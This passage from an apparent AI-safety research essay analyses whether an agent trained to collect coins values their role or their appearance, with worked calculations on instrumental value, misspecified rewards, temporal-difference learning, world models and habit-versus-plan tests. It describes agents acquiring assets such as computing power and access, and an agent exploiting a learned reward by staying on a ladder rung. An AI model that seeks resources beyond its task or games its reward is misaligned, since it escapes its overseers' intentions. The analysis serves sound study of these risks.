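A role-bound drive would produce a large gap, while an appearance-bound drive would produce almost none, with both copies still gathering coins. The documents should avoid words like "money" and "currency" because the drive might respond to them directly. The testers would also have to check that each copy recalls the new rule while walking around the town, since a role-bound agent that had forgotten the rule would gather coins just as an appearance-bound one does. Højmark and colleagues found that models which could state an implanted fact when asked often failed to recall it during a task.

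## Would an agent with an appearance-bound drive still acquire new assets?

A classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them has no other way to recognise a cow on a beach. But an agent that can plan may acquire assets its drive doesn't respond to. If it wants only gold coins but knows that blue slips buy them, it has a reason to gather slips. The prediction that new currencies fall outside an appearance-bound drive is therefore about what the agent values for its own sake, and the agent could acquire much more than that.

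### A token that buys coins

Take an agent that values gold coins at 1 each and values nothing else. It finds an unfamiliar token and expects that a dealer will exchange it for three coins with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise give nothing. The exchange takes a while, and the agent treats a coin after that delay as worth 0.95 of a coin now. The token's value as a means is:

3 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 2.565 coins

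The agent would give up two coins for the token but not three. If the dealer stops trading, the token is worth nothing to the agent. Value also passes down a chain of exchanges, so a voucher that buys one token on the same terms is worth 2.565 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 2.19 coins.

These figures depend on the agent's own estimate of the odds, so testers would have to make sure that it knows the dealer's terms.

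An agent that valued only dollars would still have a reason to gather nearly anything it could sell or use to earn more, including computing power and access, because almost everything has a price in dollars. But unlike an agent with a role-bound drive, it would convert new assets into dollars and hoard the dollars.

The difference is clearest when the exchange is a bad deal. If a token buys as much bread as three coins and the dealer offers two coins for it, a role-bound agent should refuse, because it would lose a third of the token's buying power. The appearance-bound agent should accept, because it would gain two coins. It should even spend tokens that shops accept on gold discs that it knows no shop will take.

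This adds a condition to the test with blue slips and gold discs. An appearance-bound agent will leave the slips alone only if it knows they can't buy gold coins. If they can, testers may see it gather slips and wrongly conclude that its drive is role-bound.

### What it can cost to treat a means as an end

The token is only a means, so the agent should lose interest in it once the dealer closes. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* calculates what can happen when a reward function assigns a means some of the value of what it leads to.

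The paper's example has three states. A waiting state pays 0, an intermediate state pays −1, and the goal pays a large reward M. From the waiting state, each attempt to move on succeeds with a small probability ε. From the intermediate state, the agent can either stay or go on to the goal, which then returns it to the waiting state. An agent that always moves on earns an average per step of:

ε(M − 1) / (1 + 2ε)

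With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 0.97. An agent that stays in the intermediate state earns −1 per step, the worst possible result.

Now suppose the reward function mistakenly gives 1 for the intermediate state, a hundredth of the reward for reaching the goal. Staying there earns 1 on every step, while a full trip to the goal takes 102 steps on average and earns 101. An agent that maximises this reward will therefore stay, which is the worst policy under the intended reward.

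The paper describes such mistakes as a mixture:

mistaken reward = (1 − β) · true reward + β · value

Here *value* is the future reward that a state leads to, compared with the average. Rescaling the values or adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the formula's result. In this example, a β of just over 2% is enough to make the agent stay.

The mistake is serious when the agent can't reach the goal often but can return to the means, or stay there, without limit. Money may well meet both conditions. An agent can finish an errand only when somebody gives it one, but it can often find another coin to pick up. The theorem covers only the three-state example, though, and the paper leaves a more general result to future work. The paper also describes a similar case in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward function climbed a ladder on the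 way to a key and stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

The same kind of mistake could lead an agent to pursue a new currency as an end in itself. Developers often train a reward function on people's choices between short stretches of behaviour, and people choose with later consequences in mind. The paper proves that under certain conditions, including unlimited data and comparisons of single steps, the learned reward equals value plus a constant. If people prefer behaviour that leaves the agent with blue slips because they know what the slips buy, the reward function may reward the slips themselves. Further training could then give the agent a direct drive for them.

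### Learning that a token is valuable

An agent that keeps learning after its release can come to value a token without planning at all. One common method is *temporal-difference learning*, which keeps an estimate V(s) of the future reward from each situation s and corrects it after every step:

V(s) ← V(s) + α · [r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)]

Here s′ is the next situation, r is the reward received on the way, γ is the discount for delay, and α sets the size of the correction. The bracketed term is the *temporal-difference error*, the gap between the old estimate and a better-informed one.

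Say that earlier training has given three gold coins a value of 3, and that the token starts at 0. Let γ be 0.95 and α be 0.5. The exchange pays no reward directly, so the first successful exchange raises the token's value to:

0 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.95 × 3 − 0) = 1.425

If a notice always announces the token one step earlier, the notice gains value too, starting one exchange later.

| Successful exchanges | Value of the token | Value of the notice |
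|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.43 | 0 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 2.49 | 1.35 |

If one exchange in ten fails and leaves the agent with nothing, the token's value will eventually fluctuate around 2.565. The planning agent calculated the same figure from the dealer's odds, which this agent never needed to know.

The calculation assumes that the coins' value stays fixed. If the coins no longer lead to reward and the agent keeps learning, the same rule reduces their value from 3 to 1.5 and then 0.75, and the token's value falls too. Continued learning could therefore extend a drive for useless coins to new tokens, but it could also weaken that drive unless something rewards the coins themselves.

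The token may also gain very little value if it always arrives with gold coins, which already predict the reward. Psychologists call this *blocking* in animals, and it resembles gradient starvation in classifiers. If the token does gain value, that value may attach to its appearance, and the agent would then start to gather counterfeit tokens too.

Animals can learn to value tokens in a similar way. *Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*, a study of wild macaques that trade stolen objects for food, describes a token as an object that gains value only through what the animal gets for it. Several species of monkeys and apes have learned to use tokens to request food. But according to *Macaque Monkeys Can Learn Token Values from Human Models through Vicarious Reward*, monkeys in some experiments failed to plan ahead when using tokens. An animal can therefore learn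 a token's value without having the foresight that the planning route requires.

### Agents with frozen weights

Temporal-difference learning normally changes the network's weights. If developers freeze the weights before release, the agent can adapt only through its *context*, the text and other input available to it at the time. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) writes the behaviour of such an agent as:

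π_θ(· | q, C_t)

Here θ is the weights, q is the task, and C_t is a record of earlier attempts and their rewards. The agent's behaviour can change as the record grows, even though θ stays fixed.

A frozen model may even do something like temporal-difference learning within its context. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum et al., 2024) showed that Llama 3 70B could solve simple reinforcement-learning problems this way. Some of the model's internal features closely matched temporal-difference errors, and altering them confirmed that they causally affected its value estimates. So a frozen model could learn during a session that blue slips are worth having.

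*Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* concludes, however, that when the record consists of raw attempts and rewards, the process is closer to learning from examples than to reinforcement learning. An agent whose record shows it gathering slips might then keep gathering them even if they brought no benefit. The agent also loses what it has learned when it loses the record, unless it keeps notes.

Some agents may adapt through both context and weight updates. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) compares the two, and its results suggest that reinforcement learning can improve how agents use retained experience.

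### Do trained agents have the world models they need?

To plan an exchange, an agent needs a *world model*, which predicts what will follow each action. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) proves that an agent must have learned one if it can achieve a sufficiently wide range of multi-step goals.

The proof recovers the model from the agent's choices. In the dealer example, the agent would offer the dealer ten tokens and choose between two goals, having at most k exchanges succeed or having more than k succeed. Each goal requires a different first action, so the agent's first action shows which goal it treats as more likely to be met. If exchanges succeed 90% of the time, a perfectly competent agent switches from the second goal to the first when k reaches 9. An observer can work out the approximate odds from this switch, so the agent's policy must contain them.

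For an event with probability P, the error in the recovered estimate is at most:

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

Here n is the number of steps in the longest goals the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. For P = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, the maximum error is 0.14 when n is 11 and 0.045 when n is 101. A second theorem shows that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action needs no world model.

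Richens and colleagues also tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The method recovered a fairly accurate model even though the agents failed completely at some goals, a case the first theorem doesn't cover.

That theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that every state is reachable from every other, and that the rules never change. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never acts at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes the last two assumptions for agents with a failure rate below one half.

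The assumption of fixed rules is the main difficulty for a new currency. An agent that is competent in the town of gold coins must have a model of that town, but even a perfect model would not show what blue slips will buy. Richens and colleagues argue that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than pursuing new goals in a familiar one. The agent would have to learn this from another source, such as a notice about the exchange rate or the text it was trained on before it became an agent.

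Cifuentes cautions that the theorems are about goals that refer to the actual state of the world. If a goal refers only to what the agent observes, even an optimal agent may not need to know the world behind its observations. Getting things that look like gold coins is such a goal. To buy them with tokens, the agent only has to predict that it will see coins after handing over a token. It need not understand what makes tokens or coins money.

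None of this proves that an agent uses its world model to plan. The best evidence that reward can produce planning comes from *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025), which studied an agent that had learned Sokoban, a small puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The agent had no built-in world model, but simple classifiers could predict from its internal activity where it would later push the boxes. In one example, it began to plan an attractive route, found that it was impossible, and formed a longer one. The researchers could steer the agent by altering these internal plans, so the plans were affecting its moves. However, the whole board was always visible and the rules never changed.

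Language-model agents have sometimes made poor use of predictions. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models try out actions in a simulator before taking them. In the tasks that involved acting, the simulator was a copy of the real environment, so its predictions were accurate. Some models used the simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, and most models, though not the GPT-5 models, did worse on average in these tasks when they had access to it.

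The newest of the nine models are from the GPT-5 generation, so current agents may do better. A model that doesn't use an outside simulator can still plan with its own knowledge, and working out that a token buys three coins is much easier than most of these tasks. The study does show that access to accurate predictions isn't enough to make an agent use them well.

### Reflexes and plans

A more basic objection is that planning may not serve the drive. The drive could be a reflex, such as walking towards anything gold that comes into view, which takes no account of coins the agent might get later. The agent could then know the dealer's exact terms, plan its errands expertly, and still leave the token on the ground. Turner's argument that training strengthens the circuits behind rewarded acquisition is compatible with both a reflex and a planned pursuit.

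Psychologists can test whether an animal's behaviour is habitual or planned. In experiments in the early 1980s, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The researchers then took the lever away and made the rats dislike the pellets with a drug that causes nausea. When the researchers returned the lever, which no longer delivered pellets, rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed it much less. They had never felt sick after pressing it, so they had apparently combined what they knew about the lever with what they had since learned about the pellets. Rats that had earned 500 pellets pressed about as much as before, which suggests that long practice had turned a planned action into a habit.

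Exchange can become a habit too. *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* reports that birds trained to exchange tokens for food sometimes pushed other objects through the wire mesh when no token was within reach, although they had never received food for this during the study. The paper suggests that the birds had learned to associate the act of exchanging with food, and that they did not fully understand that the token stood for food.

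Testers could run a version of the rat experiment on an agent that gathers tokens to buy gold coins. They would tell the agent that the dealer has closed before it experiences a failed exchange. A planning agent that understands and remembers the news should stop gathering tokens immediately. An agent that relies on a learned value might need several failures first. With the numbers in the table, its estimate would fall from 2.49 to 1.25 after one failure and to 0.62 after two.

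A reflex may extend further in an agent that reasons in words, such as a language model, than it would in the town, because what the agent writes becomes part of its own input. If the agent works out that an unfamiliar credit "can be sold for dollars", the word "dollars" is now in its input and could trigger a drive that responds to that word. The agent would then pursue the credit even though its drive contains no plan. Nobody appears to have tested this.

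The table shows what each kind of drive should lead to if the agent knows what every object does, has no task to carry out, and does not trigger its own reflex by reasoning about coins.

| Object on offer | Role-bound drive | Appearance-bound, planned | Appearance-bound, reflex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slips that buy bread and gold coins | Gathers them | Gathers them and buys coins | Leaves them |
| Slips that buy bread but no coins | Gathers them | Leaves them | Leaves them |
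| Slips that buy only worthless gold discs | Leaves them | Gathers them and buys discs | Leaves them |
| Worthless gold discs in plain view | Leaves them | Gathers them | Gathers them |

Developers would need different precautions for a planned appearance-bound drive and a reflexive one. If the drive is planned, preventing the agent from converting new assets into dollars would remove its reason to gather them, provided it knew the block would last and had no other way to profit from them. The block would not affect a reflex, which depends on whether the familiar cue appears in the agent's input.
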